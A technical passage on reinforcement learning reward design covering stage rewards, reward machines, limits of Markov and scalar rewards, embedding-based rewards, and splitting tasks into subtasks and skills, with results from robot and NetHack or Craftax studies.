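An agent that trains from the start of the task gets most of its experience in the early stages, as the five-stage example shows. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on a real robot that packs a phone into a box. The task has four stages and takes about 700 steps. The robot positions the base of the box, places the phone, turns the lid and passes it to the other hand, and closes the box.

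The policy had already learned from demonstrations and succeeded in 30% of trials. It then trained further in a *world model*, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after each action. The training method compares a group of attempts from the same starting point, so the policy learns nothing from a group whose attempts all earn the same reward. With a reward only for the finished task, attempts earned different rewards in 51% of groups. Rewards for each stage raised this to 94%.

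Zhou and colleagues also tried starting attempts at the beginning of any stage, choosing stages either in the proportions in which full attempts reach them or equally often. The table shows the results over 20 real trials per policy. Every policy completed stage 1 in all 20 trials, and the columns for stages 2 to 4 count completions among the trials that reached that stage.

| Training | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Full task |
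|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 10/20 | 7/10 | 6/7 | 30% |
| Full attempts, final reward | 11/20 | 11/11 | 10/11 | 50% |
| Full attempts, stage rewards | 18/20 | 16/18 | 11/16 | 55% |
| Restarts, natural proportions | 18/20 | 18/18 | 4/18 | 20% |
| Restarts, equal proportions | 17/20 | 16/17 | 15/16 | 75% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in the share of practice given to each stage. The robot completed the final stage in 4 of 18 attempts with natural proportions, compared with 15 of 16 when all stages had equal practice. With natural proportions, it did worse at that stage than before the training, perhaps because updates for the early stages overwrote what it had learned from demonstrations.

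The other comparisons are less certain. The difference between 50% and 55% is a single trial. Restarts also shorten the sequences that the world model must predict, which reduces its errors, so they may help for reasons unrelated to practice.

A single reward at the end still raised the agent's success rate from 30% to 50%, because the demonstrations had made success common enough to learn from. An untrained agent in the five-stage example would succeed too rarely to learn this way.

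### Telling this failure from a wrong reward

An agent that has not found the best behaviour can look exactly like one that is correctly following a bad reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows this in a grid of 25 squares. The agent loses 0.1 points for each ordinary step and gains 10 at the goal, which is eight steps away. If it falls into a pit, the episode ends and it normally loses 10 points, but students can change this penalty.

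If the reward for the pit is +5, the agent may learn to jump into it. At a discount factor of 0.95, the nearest pit gives a return of 4.00 and the goal gives 6.38, so an agent that jumps in has not explored enough. If the reward for the pit is +20, the pit's return rises to 16.86 and jumping in is the best policy.

Nobody can compute the best policy for a complex task, but a designer can often find one good episode. In his lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng suggests comparing a trained helicopter controller with a human pilot on the training objective. If the human flies better and also scores better, the learning algorithm has failed to optimise the objective. If the human flies better but doesn't score better, the objective is wrong. To apply this test to a generated reward, the designer can score a successful episode by a human or a script with the same reward and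 discount factor as the agent.

Three further checks help to locate the problem.

| Check | Exploration or credit assignment problem | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate of each stage, among episodes that reach it | Progress stops at one stage, and the reward stops rising too | The reward keeps rising but completion does not |
| Reward variance along episodes | The reward hardly changes between stages, compared with its noise | The reward changes clearly, but rises for the wrong behaviour |
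| Restarts from later states | The agent learns to finish when it starts close to the goal | The agent still prefers something other than finishing |

The completion rate for each stage should count only the episodes that reach it. In the phone task, demonstrations alone gave 30% success overall, mostly because of failures before the box-closing stage. Half of all trials failed at placing the phone, and the robot closed the box in six of the seven trials that got that far.

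For the variance check, the designer should plot the reward over one successful episode and several of the agent's episodes. If the reward rises steadily in the successful episode but stays flat in the agent's, the agent probably needs easier starting points. If it stays flat in both until the very end, the reward needs more detail.

Starting the agent partway through the task is the most direct test, though it requires a simulator or a robot that someone can set up at that stage. GORDON's shoe-placing policy started with the box already open and still failed 97.5% of the time without the bonus, so the difficulty of reaching that stage could not have caused the failures. When the agent learns to finish from a late start, the designer can gradually move the start earlier, as in the reverse curriculum, and see where learning stops.

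A reward can pass these tests and still be wrong. A human episode may score higher than anything the agent has done so far, while an untried shortcut would score higher than the human episode.

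## Order, memory and conditions in a single reward

Better exploration cannot help an agent if its reward is the same for success and failure. This happens when the task description mentions order or past events, but the reward depends only on the current screen or the last few moves. One example is Discovery Hunger, a NetHack task in which the agent must find the Gnomish Mines, eat there once it is hungry, and then go to Delphi.

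### Two histories that end on the same screen

Consider two games:

- In game A, the agent finds the Mines, gets hungry, eats there, climbs back to the main dungeon and arrives at Delphi after 5,000 moves.
- In game B, the agent ignores the Mines, eats on level 4 when it gets hungry and arrives at Delphi after 2,000 moves.

Suppose the agent arrives at Delphi with the same health and items in both games, so the two screens differ only in the turn counter. Only game A fulfils the instruction, but a reward that depends on what the screen shows has to be the same for both. If arriving earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.999, the arrival adds 0.0067 to the return in game A and 0.135 in game B. The wrong behaviour therefore earns 20 times as much, so a better learning algorithm would only learn it sooner.

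The designer could add a reward of 1 for eating in the Mines while hungry, since the screen does show that. But the agent could then stay in the Mines and collect the reward every time it gets hungry, because the tenth meal looks the same as the first.

A short window of past moves helps a little. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a player whose status is "hungry" may have been overfull or fainting a short while ago, and the two cases call for different behaviour. MaestroMotif's judge could therefore use the previous 100 steps, but in game A the agent may have eaten thousands of moves before it reaches Delphi.

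### Adding memory

A program can solve this by recording the relevant events in two flags, one for finding the Mines and one for eating there after getting hungry. Each flag starts at "no" and, once set to "yes", stays "yes" for the rest of the game. The table adds game C, in which the agent visits the Mines but eats somewhere else.

| Game | Place | Found the Mines | Ate there after getting hungry | Reward |
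|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delphi | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| B | Delphi | No | No | 0 |
| C | Delphi | Yes | No | 0 |

This is still a single reward, and it is Markov once the state includes the flags. The earlier reward lacked information about the past, and splitting it into several numbers would not have added that information.

The agent needs the flags too. On the level where the Mines branch off, the correct staircase depends on whether the agent has already eaten in the Mines. A policy that receives only the current screen cannot distinguish the first visit to that level from the second. MaestroMotif's policies had memory, so in principle they could learn to track whether the agent had eaten, but giving them the flags as input is easier.

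MaestroMotif's program for this task keeps such flags to choose between skills, but Klissarov and colleagues did not train an agent on a single reward that included them. Such an agent might still have failed, because the flags make the intended behaviour optimal but no easier to find.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this limit in general. One of their definitions of a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward captures such a task if all the acceptable policies share the highest return and every other policy gets less. They proved that for some tasks and environments, no Markov reward does this. The same holds if the task is a ranking of policies or of sequences of moves.

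A version of one of their examples has two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. Pressing either button moves the agent to the other room. The task is to press red in one room and blue in the other, and it doesn't matter which room gets which colour. Let a and b be the total discounted rewards from always pressing red and always pressing blue in the first room, and let c and d be the same totals for the second room.

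| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | Yes | a + d |
| Blue, then red | Yes | b + c |
| Red in both | No | a + c |
| Blue in both | No | b + d |

The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of numbers can therefore make both acceptable returns higher than both unacceptable ones. But if the state includes the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for changing colour captures the task, so one remembered fact is enough here, as it was with Delphi.

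A single reward always works when only one policy is acceptable and that policy chooses its actions from the current state alone: +1 when the agent takes the action that the policy would take, and −1 otherwise (*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, 2022). But the designer has to know the solution already to write this reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward should also rank the imperfect policies correctly.

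Abel and colleagues tested how common this problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the settings they tried, they found some sets that no Markov reward could capture. The share of sets that a reward could capture fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies differ greatly from the tasks people describe in words, so these shares are weak evidence of how often a Markov reward would fail to capture a real instruction.

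They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment. A reward that works in one environment may fail in another, and for some tasks no single reward works in both environments even though each has a suitable one. This matters for text specifications because people usually expect one sentence to apply everywhere.

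### When one number is enough

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries that produce one history or another. The first four conditions are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

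1. *Completeness*: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
2. *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a lottery between A and some third option is better than the same lottery with B in place of A.
4. *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

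If a goal meets these conditions, every history h has a utility u(h), and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility. A scalar reward follows immediately. After history h, the reward for the next step t is the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h, t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. For Discovery Hunger, u is 0 until the agent fulfills the instruction and 1 afterward, so the reward is 1 on arrival at Delphi in game A and 0 everywhere else. In general this reward depends on the entire history, but here the two flags summarize the part that matters.

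A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues introduce. Take any two histories A and B and put the same step t in front of both. The gap between their utilities may shrink by some factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it may not change in any other way:

u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Discovery Hunger breaks this rule. Let A be a walk to Delphi and B a walk to some other level. Neither includes a meal in the Mines, so both have utility 0 and the right-hand side is 0. Let t be the step in which the hungry agent eats in the Mines. Then t followed by A fulfils the instruction, but t followed by B does not, so the left-hand side is 1. The two-button task also breaks the rule.

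*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that designers accept these conditions whenever they write a reward, even if they don't notice. Completeness, for example, rules out goals involving values nobody can rank against each other. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples.

### Trade-offs, risk and possibilities

A single reward cannot express some instructions, even with memory. Skalse and Abate examined whether a Markov reward could rank every policy correctly for each of three kinds of task.

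A Markov reward can provably combine objectives only as a weighted sum. Suppose an instruction asks for both gold and exploration, and the designer judges each policy by its lower score on the two. One policy scores 10 for gold and 0 for exploration, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. The third should win, since its lower score is 4 and the others' is 0. With positive weights w and v, the third policy gets 4w + 4v. But the larger of 10w and 10v is at least 5w + 5v, so one of the first two always wins. Strict priorities, such as "safety first, then speed", also can't be expressed as a Markov reward except in trivial cases.

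Memory does not help when an instruction limits an average. Suppose the agent should collect as much gold as possible while taking no more than 1 point of damage per game on average. Plan A yields 5 gold and 1 damage, and plan B yields 10 gold and 2 damage, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Suppose instead that the agent flips a coin before each game and does nothing if it lands heads. Plan A now averages 2.5 gold and 0.5 damage, and plan B averages 5 gold and 1 damage. Both are within the limit, so B is better because it yields more gold. This reversal violates independence, so the preferences have no utility function that a sum of rewards could match. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, in which a constraint also violates continuity.

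*Risk.* A cautious designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution with a curved utility such as the square root, which gives 2.24 for the certain return and 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more, no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the returns of every conceivable sequence of moves; it can only rescale them or shift them by a constant. Memory does help here, because if the state includes the total earned so far and there is no discounting, the designer can reward the increase in the square root of that total at each step.

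An instruction may also concern what the agent could do, as in "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". If the agent never returned, a record of its play doesn't show whether it could have. For any one known environment, a designer can list the states that have no way back and penalise them, but NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, so the designer would need a new list each time. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward can express such an instruction in every environment, unless the instruction doesn't really depend on what is possible.

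None of these tasks is beyond reinforcement learning as a whole, since researchers have built specialised algorithms for many of them.

### The argument over scalar reward

The best-known case for scalar reward is *Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They argue that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They also prefer a general method to specialised ones, because a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

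Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the agent should receive a list of rewards, one for each objective. They accept that a scalar reward can produce some abilities, such as imitation. But a weighted sum can never rank some reasonable compromises first, like the policy above that scored 4 and 4. They also reverse the argument about generality, since a single reward is just a list with one entry. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when its user's priorities change, but one that has only received the sum lacks the separate information it would need to do this. They believe this makes scalar reward riskier for powerful systems.

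Vamplew and colleagues make the stronger argument about trade-offs between objectives, and the proof by Skalse and Abate supports them. Silver and his co-authors are right about risk only if the reward can depend on what the agent has already earned. Neither position settles how to handle order. On Discovery Hunger, several rewards that depend only on the current screen would fail just as a single one does, but a single reward with two flags would not.

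### Reward machines

The general form of the flags is a *reward machine*, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe in detail. It is a small diagram of states, with arrows that say which event leads from one state to the next and what reward it brings. One possible machine for Discovery Hunger is:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
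| Start | Enters the Mines | Mines found | 0 |
| Start | Reaches Delphi | Failed | 0 |
| Mines found | Eats in the Mines after getting hungry | Fed | 0 |
| Mines found | Reaches Delphi | Failed | 0 |
| Fed | Reaches Delphi | Done | 1 |

At every step, a *labelling function* checks which events have occurred. The machine then moves along the matching arrow, or stays where it is if no arrow matches, and the agent receives the reward. To write the table, the designer has to settle questions that the sentence leaves open. For example, this version ends the episode if the agent reaches Delphi too early, but the sentence could also mean that the agent may go back and try again.

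The reward is Markov in the pair (s, u), where s is the environment's state and u is the machine's current state, but not in s alone. Any standard algorithm can therefore learn the task if it receives both s and u.

The machine also lets the agent learn more from each step. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office. Suppose it walks into the office without coffee. An ordinary algorithm learns only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. But the machine specifies that the same step would have earned 1 if the agent had been carrying coffee, so the program can add that imagined experience to the training data. By the time the agent first finds coffee, it may already know the way to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues also compute a potential for each of the machine's states, which gives a dense reward with the usual guarantee of potential-based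 shaping.

Reward machines have finite memory, so they cannot count without limit. They can count up to a fixed number by having one state for each value, but this quickly becomes clumsy. The task Golden Exit requires 20 gold pieces and 25 defeated monsters. Tracking both takes 21 × 26 = 546 states, and recording which levels the agent has visited takes more.

Logical formulas are another way to write such tasks. In *linear temporal logic*, which has symbols for "until" (U) and "eventually" (F), the core of Discovery Hunger is

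(¬delphi U meal) ∧ F delphi

This means the agent is not at Delphi until it has eaten in the Mines, and that it eventually reaches Delphi. According to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), reward machines can express everything this logic can for finite episodes.

### What an embedding loses

Comparing embeddings avoids this machinery, because the whole instruction goes into the text encoder at once. But the comparison loses much of the instruction's information about order.

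Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested four models on more than 50,000 cases. In many of them, the model had to match an image to one of two captions that differ only in word order, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing would be right half the time. CLIP was right 56% of the time on spatial relations, 61% on verbs and 62% on which property belongs to which object. Another model, BLIP, gave the caption "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

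They suspect that contrastive training is the cause, because a model can usually pick the right caption out of a batch from the words alone, without using their order. When they shuffled the words in captions from two standard datasets, most models matched images to captions almost as well as before. Training with rearranged captions as wrong answers improved the models considerably. Huang and colleagues had less success with a similar approach on game episodes, where altered pairs still got high scores.

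The information may still be in the embeddings. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained simple classifiers to read an object's colour from a CLIP embedding of a scene with two objects. The classifiers were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for text, where guessing among eight colours would give about 12%. But when they used the cosine to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, accuracy on the same scenes was 56%. The cosine fails because the two encoders represent the pairing of colours and objects differently. Applying a learned linear transformation to the text embeddings recovered much of the lost accuracy. This transformation may help with "lift the red cube, not the blue one", but it has not been shown to help with the order of events.

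That also requires the reward to have access to the earlier events. MineCLIP's reward uses only the latest 16 frames, and games A and B have the same last 16 frames. CLIP's text encoder is also limited to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). The 26-word instruction for Discovery Hunger fits easily, but a page of rules would not.

An idealised example shows another problem, which could be called dilution. Suppose an instruction has three clauses, such as "chop wood, then build a hut, then light a fire". Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the embeddings of the clauses, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and suppose the embedding of the full instruction is their sum. That sum has length √3. A frame of the agent chopping wood has the embedding c₁, so its cosine similarity to the instruction is

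c₁ · (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / √3 = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577

A frame of the agent chopping wood, building, or lighting a fire scores 0.577, so an agent that only chops wood earns as much per step as one that does all three in turn. If finding a building site and walking there takes 100 steps that score zero, the first agent earns 520 over 900 steps and the second earns only 462. The sum is also the same in any order, so changing the task to "light a fire, then chop wood" would not change the reward.

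MineCLIP's DELTA rule rewards only the change in the score, which does not help here. Both agents start at 0 and end at 0.577, so both earn 0.577 in total. A window that covered all three activities equally could score 1, but only if they all fitted into it, and the score would still not depend on their order.

In practice, the embeddings of a sentence's clauses are rarely at right angles, and a text encoder doesn't simply add them up. The example shows how a reward could stop short of the full task, but it doesn't predict the score a particular model would give.

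### Reward machines written by language models

Designers have mostly built reward machines by hand, which takes expertise. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write them from a task description and a picture of the environment. GPT-4o also writes a labelling function in Python and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model critiques the draft, and a person can correct it. During training, the agent receives the embedding of the current instruction, which identifies the part of the task the agent is on. The machine keeps track of the order, so the text encoder has to handle only one step at a time.

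On three hard grid-world tasks with keys, doors and obstacles, agents with these machines earned nearly the maximum reward, while the comparison agents made no progress. In a three-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, an agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. The results are averages over three training runs.

These experiments do not isolate the benefit of memory, because the machines also reward each completed step. In a task with a key and a door, the game's state already records whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. A Markov reward could therefore express the task, and the gain probably comes from the denser reward. A test on several tasks at once separated the method's two parts, instructions and rewards. Agents that received only the instructions did badly, and agents that received only the rewards did better but struggled because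 they didn't know which step they were on. Agents that received both performed well even with ten tasks.

A labelling function in Python needs access to the state of the environment. *RM-VLM* (2026) replaces the function with a vision-language model (VLM). A language model first writes a list of events that all the tasks share and a machine for each task. The VLM then marks the steps in recorded episodes at which each event holds. The method treats these labels as noisy, since the VLM can be wrong.

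Such errors do more damage when the reward has a memory. If a VLM wrongly reports a meal in the Mines on 0.1% of steps, the chance of at least one false report over 2,000 steps is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%. A single false report permanently advances the machine, and the agent can then go straight to Delphi and collect the full reward. Requiring two reports in a row would cut the chance to about 0.2% if the errors were independent, but they often aren't, because a scene that misleads the model on one frame is likely to mislead it on the next.

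## Splitting a task description into stages, subgoals or skills

A reward machine needs a list of events, and somebody has to get that list out of a sentence. The same goes for stage rewards and skills. A *stage* is one part of a task with a place in the order, and a *subgoal* is the condition that ends it. The procedure for splitting a text specification is much the same in each case:

1. List the subtasks that the sentence asks for or implies.
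2. Keep those whose completion a program or a model can check, and which bring the agent closer to finishing.
3. Record which subtasks must come before which.
4. Give each subtask a reward, but don't let these rewards outweigh the reward for finishing.
5. Decide whether one policy learns the whole task or each part gets its own.
6. Decide where training episodes start, and whether the parts train together or apart.

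### Choosing the subtasks

A language model can do most of the first three steps. *STRUCTRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses one to improve vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Its 16 main tasks take place in simulated kitchens and last between 800 and 2,900 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 receives the task command and a set of written rules, but no examples or demonstrations. It must split the command into ordered subtasks, each phrased in a fixed form, such as "grasp" or "place" followed by an object.

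The example of packing a lunch shows how the checks work. "Approach box" is not verifiable because no clear yes-or-no condition marks when the robot has approached. "Open gripper" is easy to verify but doesn't mark progress, since the gripper may also open during a failed attempt. The remaining subtasks are to open the box, add the chicken and the apple in either order, and close the box.

A rule-based program then turns each phrase into a test of the simulator's state. "Place the apple in the box" becomes a test of whether the apple is inside the box. The program discards subtasks that are already complete at the start, duplicate another subtask, or can't be timed reliably in the demonstrations, which leaves an average of 2.4 subtasks per task.

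The quality of the lists affects the result. When a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the lists, average success after training fell from 49.1% to 45.7%. That was still higher than the 41.5% reached by the best competing reinforcement learning method, which didn't split the tasks.

### Paying for each subtask

In StructRL, each subtask pays once, and only after everything that has to precede it. Closing an empty lunch box therefore earns nothing. The payment also depends on speed:

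reward = 0.6 / (1 + T/T_d)

Here T is the time since the last rewarded subtask, and T_d is the average time the subtask took in the demonstrations. A robot that matches this average receives a reward of 0.3 for the subtask. It receives 0.4 if it takes half as long and 0.2 if it takes twice as long. The reward for finishing the whole task is 2.

Most of the improvement came from adding subtask rewards. With a reward only for finishing, the robot succeeded in 41.3% of episodes. A fixed reward of 0.3 per subtask, in any order, raised this to 47.4%. Making the subtask reward depend on speed added 0.5 points, and enforcing the order added another 1.3. These two gains are about as large as the variation between evaluation runs. Enforcing the order may have mattered little because the policies had already learned from demonstrations that followed the right order.

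The speed adjustment can also lower the success rate. When Yin and colleagues replaced the demonstration times with equal shares of the episode, success fell to 43.1%, lower than with fixed rewards.

They also varied how finely the language model split the tasks. For this test they relaxed the progress check, so that the finest lists included small movements such as closing the gripper's fingers.

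| Average number of rewarded subtasks | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2 |
| 1 | 45.9 |
| 2.4 | 49.1 |
| 5 | 50.4 |
| 10 | 46.6 |
| 14 | 44.1 |
| 29 | 43.6 |
| 52 | 37.6 |

Yin and colleagues trained one policy per setting, so small differences between neighbouring rows could be chance, but the rise and fall is clear. One cause of the fall is that the total subtask reward grows with the number of subtasks. At 0.3 each, five subtasks give 1.5 and finishing gives 2, so a robot that misses the last subtask and never finishes gets 1.2 out of 3.5. With 52 subtasks, the same robot gets 15.3 out of 17.6, so finishing adds relatively little. When they capped the total in the setting with 14 subtasks, success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%.

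The other cause is rewarding a movement before it has achieved anything. With five subtasks per task, success fell from 50.4% to 47.4% when nearly all the rewards were moved earlier in the same movement, for instance from a completed grasp to the moment just before it. The number and order of the rewards stayed the same.

Splitting helps less when tasks are short. On three sets of simpler tabletop tasks, StructRL averaged 95.7%, compared with 94.7% for a method that rewards only the final outcome.

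### Measuring progress inside a subtask

A reward for each completed subtask can still be sparse if one subtask is hard to complete by chance. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, have GPT-4o write code that measures progress within each subtask as well. From a description of the task and the state variables, it produces three things in one response:

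- a list of subtasks, each a verb and a noun, such as "grasp object"
- a function that reads the current state and returns the current subtask
- a function Φ that returns the overall progress

The agent's reward is a success bonus plus the potential-based shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is progress. A single policy learns the whole task and takes an embedding of the current subtask's name as an additional input.

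This method reached nearly 100% success on two simulated robot tasks, picking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright. The competing methods, including Text2Reward, which doesn't split the task, stayed below 15%. Both tasks are short compared with packing a lunch, so these results are weaker evidence about long tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the agent Φ itself as a reward at every step. The episode reward kept rising while the success rate first rose and then fell. To see how this can happen, suppose a cautious policy always reaches a progress of 0.8 and stays there, while a bolder one finishes half the time and otherwise drops the object, leaving progress at 0.2. Over the next 400 steps, the cautious policy collects 0.8 × 400 = 320 and the bolder one averages 0.6 × 400 = 240. If the agent is instead rewarded only for changes in progress, plus a bonus of 1 for success,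 the cautious policy gets 0.8 and the bolder one averages 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 (without discounting).

The subtask names helped only when the agent also trained on the progress reward. In that setting, removing the names slowed learning and hurt performance on new tasks. When the agent trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward instead, it did about as well with the names as without them.

Because the code determines the subtask from the current state alone, it cannot handle a task like Discovery Hunger unless the state includes a record of the meal.

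### Recognising stages from video

On a real robot, no simulator reports that the apple is in the box, so a model has to recognise the stage from camera images. It can embed the image and the name of each subtask, then pick the subtask with the highest cosine similarity to the image. *SARM* criticises an earlier method, REDS, for doing this because the choice becomes unreliable when subtask descriptions are alike. Suppose an image scores 0.251 for "fold the left sleeve" and 0.249 for "fold the right sleeve". Random variation of 0.005 could switch the stage. If the second stage starts 20% further into the task, a single mistake would make the robot's estimated progress jump forward or back by 20% of the task in one frame.

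SARM doesn't test this explanation separately, but the explanation fits the earlier finding that CLIP gives similar scores to sentences with mostly the same words. SARM's solution is to train a network to classify the stage from labelled videos and the positions of the robot's joints, so the names of the stages don't matter. A second network estimates progress within the stage.

To make the training labels, people mark where each subtask starts and ends in the demonstrations. SARM then computes the average share of a demonstration that each subtask takes. For a frame in subtask k, the progress label is

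y = P + α_k × τ

where P is the total share of the earlier subtasks, α_k is the share of this one, and τ runs from 0 to 1 within it. Suppose the three stages of folding a T-shirt take 20%, 50% and 30% of the time on average. A frame halfway through the second stage gets 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, whether flattening the shirt took ten seconds or a minute in that particular video. With labels based only on elapsed time, a fully flattened shirt could get anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

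SARM sorted 35 of 36 real robot attempts correctly into successes, partial successes and failures. ReWiND, a model trained on elapsed time, got 27 right. SARM's training data included rewound videos, a technique from ReWiND. Without them, SARM got 30 right, because it often failed to detect when a robot lost progress.

These scores were mainly used to choose what a robot should imitate. Each short piece of a demonstration got more weight if it increased predicted progress. The table shows successes out of 12 trials.

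| Demonstrations used | Fold a flattened shirt | Fold a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All, weighted equally | 1 | 0 |
| Only those under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

An error in SARM's score does limited damage here because it only changes the weight given to a human demonstration. But an agent that explores could seek out actions that the score mistakenly rates too highly.

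Stage recognition can also fail because the evidence is out of sight. When a robot has to put an item in a drawer and close it, the final image looks nearly the same whether or not the item is inside. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives its reward model a memory of the episode and trains it on demonstrations with the steps in the wrong order. For example, a program takes a video of opening the drawer, placing the item and closing the drawer, and makes a copy in which the closing comes before the placing. The model is trained to output a score of zero from the first misplaced step onwards.

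On 18 simulated tasks that the reward model had not seen, policies trained by imitation alone succeeded in 7.8% of trials, and further training with the learned reward raised this to 31.8%. On the nine tasks with strict prerequisites, RoboLongR averaged 37.8%, compared with 23.6% for ReWiND. Its lead over the strongest competitor was smaller on tasks that allow a flexible order, as one would expect if the training on order produced the lead. But that training can also make the reward penalise a different order that would have worked.

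Exact tests of the state are still the better choice where they are available. Yin and colleagues compared StructRL's rewards with progress scores from Robometer on ten tabletop tasks. Two robot policies that started at 90.6% reached 94.2% and 93.0% with Robometer, and 96.6% and 96.2% with StructRL. Robometer's training data included these tasks, so it may do worse on new ones.

### Skills with preconditions

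Unlike a stage, which belongs to one task, a skill can be used in many. In *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 reads a game's manual and proposes skills, each with a list of *preconditions* and *effects*. For making an iron pickaxe, the preconditions are a crafting table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe and enough wood, iron and coal. The effects are that the agent gains the pickaxe and loses the materials.

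Because one skill's effects can satisfy another's preconditions, an ordinary planning program can work out the order. Training then goes as follows:

1. The planner finds the first skill on the way to the goal that the agent hasn't learned.
2. The agent runs the skills it already has until the new skill's preconditions hold.
3. It practises the new skill, using a reward and a stopping rule that the language model wrote in code.
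4. After the first successes, the language model compares ten successful episodes with its description of the skill and corrects the description. If there was a mistake, training on that skill starts again.
5. Once the skill succeeds 30% of the time, the agent moves on to the next one.

The corrections mattered a great deal. GPT-5's first estimate for getting a diamond was 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron, when 9, 5 and 1 are enough. With the wrong numbers, the agent spent much of its training collecting materials it didn't need.

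The language model needs a record of the whole episode, not just its start and end. Suppose a recipe needs three pieces of iron but the planner supplies two. The agent will occasionally find another piece nearby and succeed. From the start alone, two pieces would seem to be enough, but the full episode shows the agent picking up the third.

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the method in Craftax, a survival game that combines elements of Crafter and NetHack. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs. The diamond task uses a simpler version of the game. "Restarts" means the agent often begins an episode at a saved point where the new skill's preconditions already hold.

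| Agent | Collect a diamond | Enter the dungeon | Enter the Gnomish Mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent without skills | 46.9 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| SCALAR | 88.2 | 58.4 | 9.1 |
| SCALAR without restarts | 88.2 | 58.9 | 1.3 |
| SCALAR without restarts or corrections | 67.3 | 22.9 | 0.0 |

The comparison with the first row doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the agents without skills earned rewards for every achievement in the game, including many unrelated to diamonds, while SCALAR trained only on what the goal required. The last two rows differ only in the corrections, so they give better evidence about the effect of the corrections.

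### Connecting the parts

A skill can achieve its own goal and still leave the agent in a bad position for the next one. Suppose a rushed way of collecting iron takes 20 steps but leaves the agent injured beside a monster, so the next skill succeeds only 30% of the time. A careful way takes 40 steps, and the next skill then succeeds 90% of the time. Each success earns a reward of 1, the next skill takes 50 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99.

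| | Reward from collecting iron | Reward from both skills |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Careful | 0.67 | 1.03 |

An agent that trains the first skill in isolation learns to rush. SCALAR avoids this by counting the rewards of later skills when it updates earlier ones. It also keeps updating the earlier skills while the agent practises new ones, because they otherwise get worse as training continues.

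Separate skills can share part of a network. In SCALAR's tests, skills that shared one or two early layers did better than skills that shared nothing or everything. They succeeded in about 60% of attempts at a task that required killing eight orcs, compared with about 50% at either extreme. MaestroMotif, in contrast, collapsed when each skill had its own output layer, so the right amount of sharing probably depends on how evenly the skills get practice.

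StructRL and the progress reward model show that a single policy can also learn all the stages. This avoids switching between policies and suits tasks where the stages need similar movements. Separate skills make more sense if the same parts recur in many tasks or if the policy keeps forgetting one part as it learns another.

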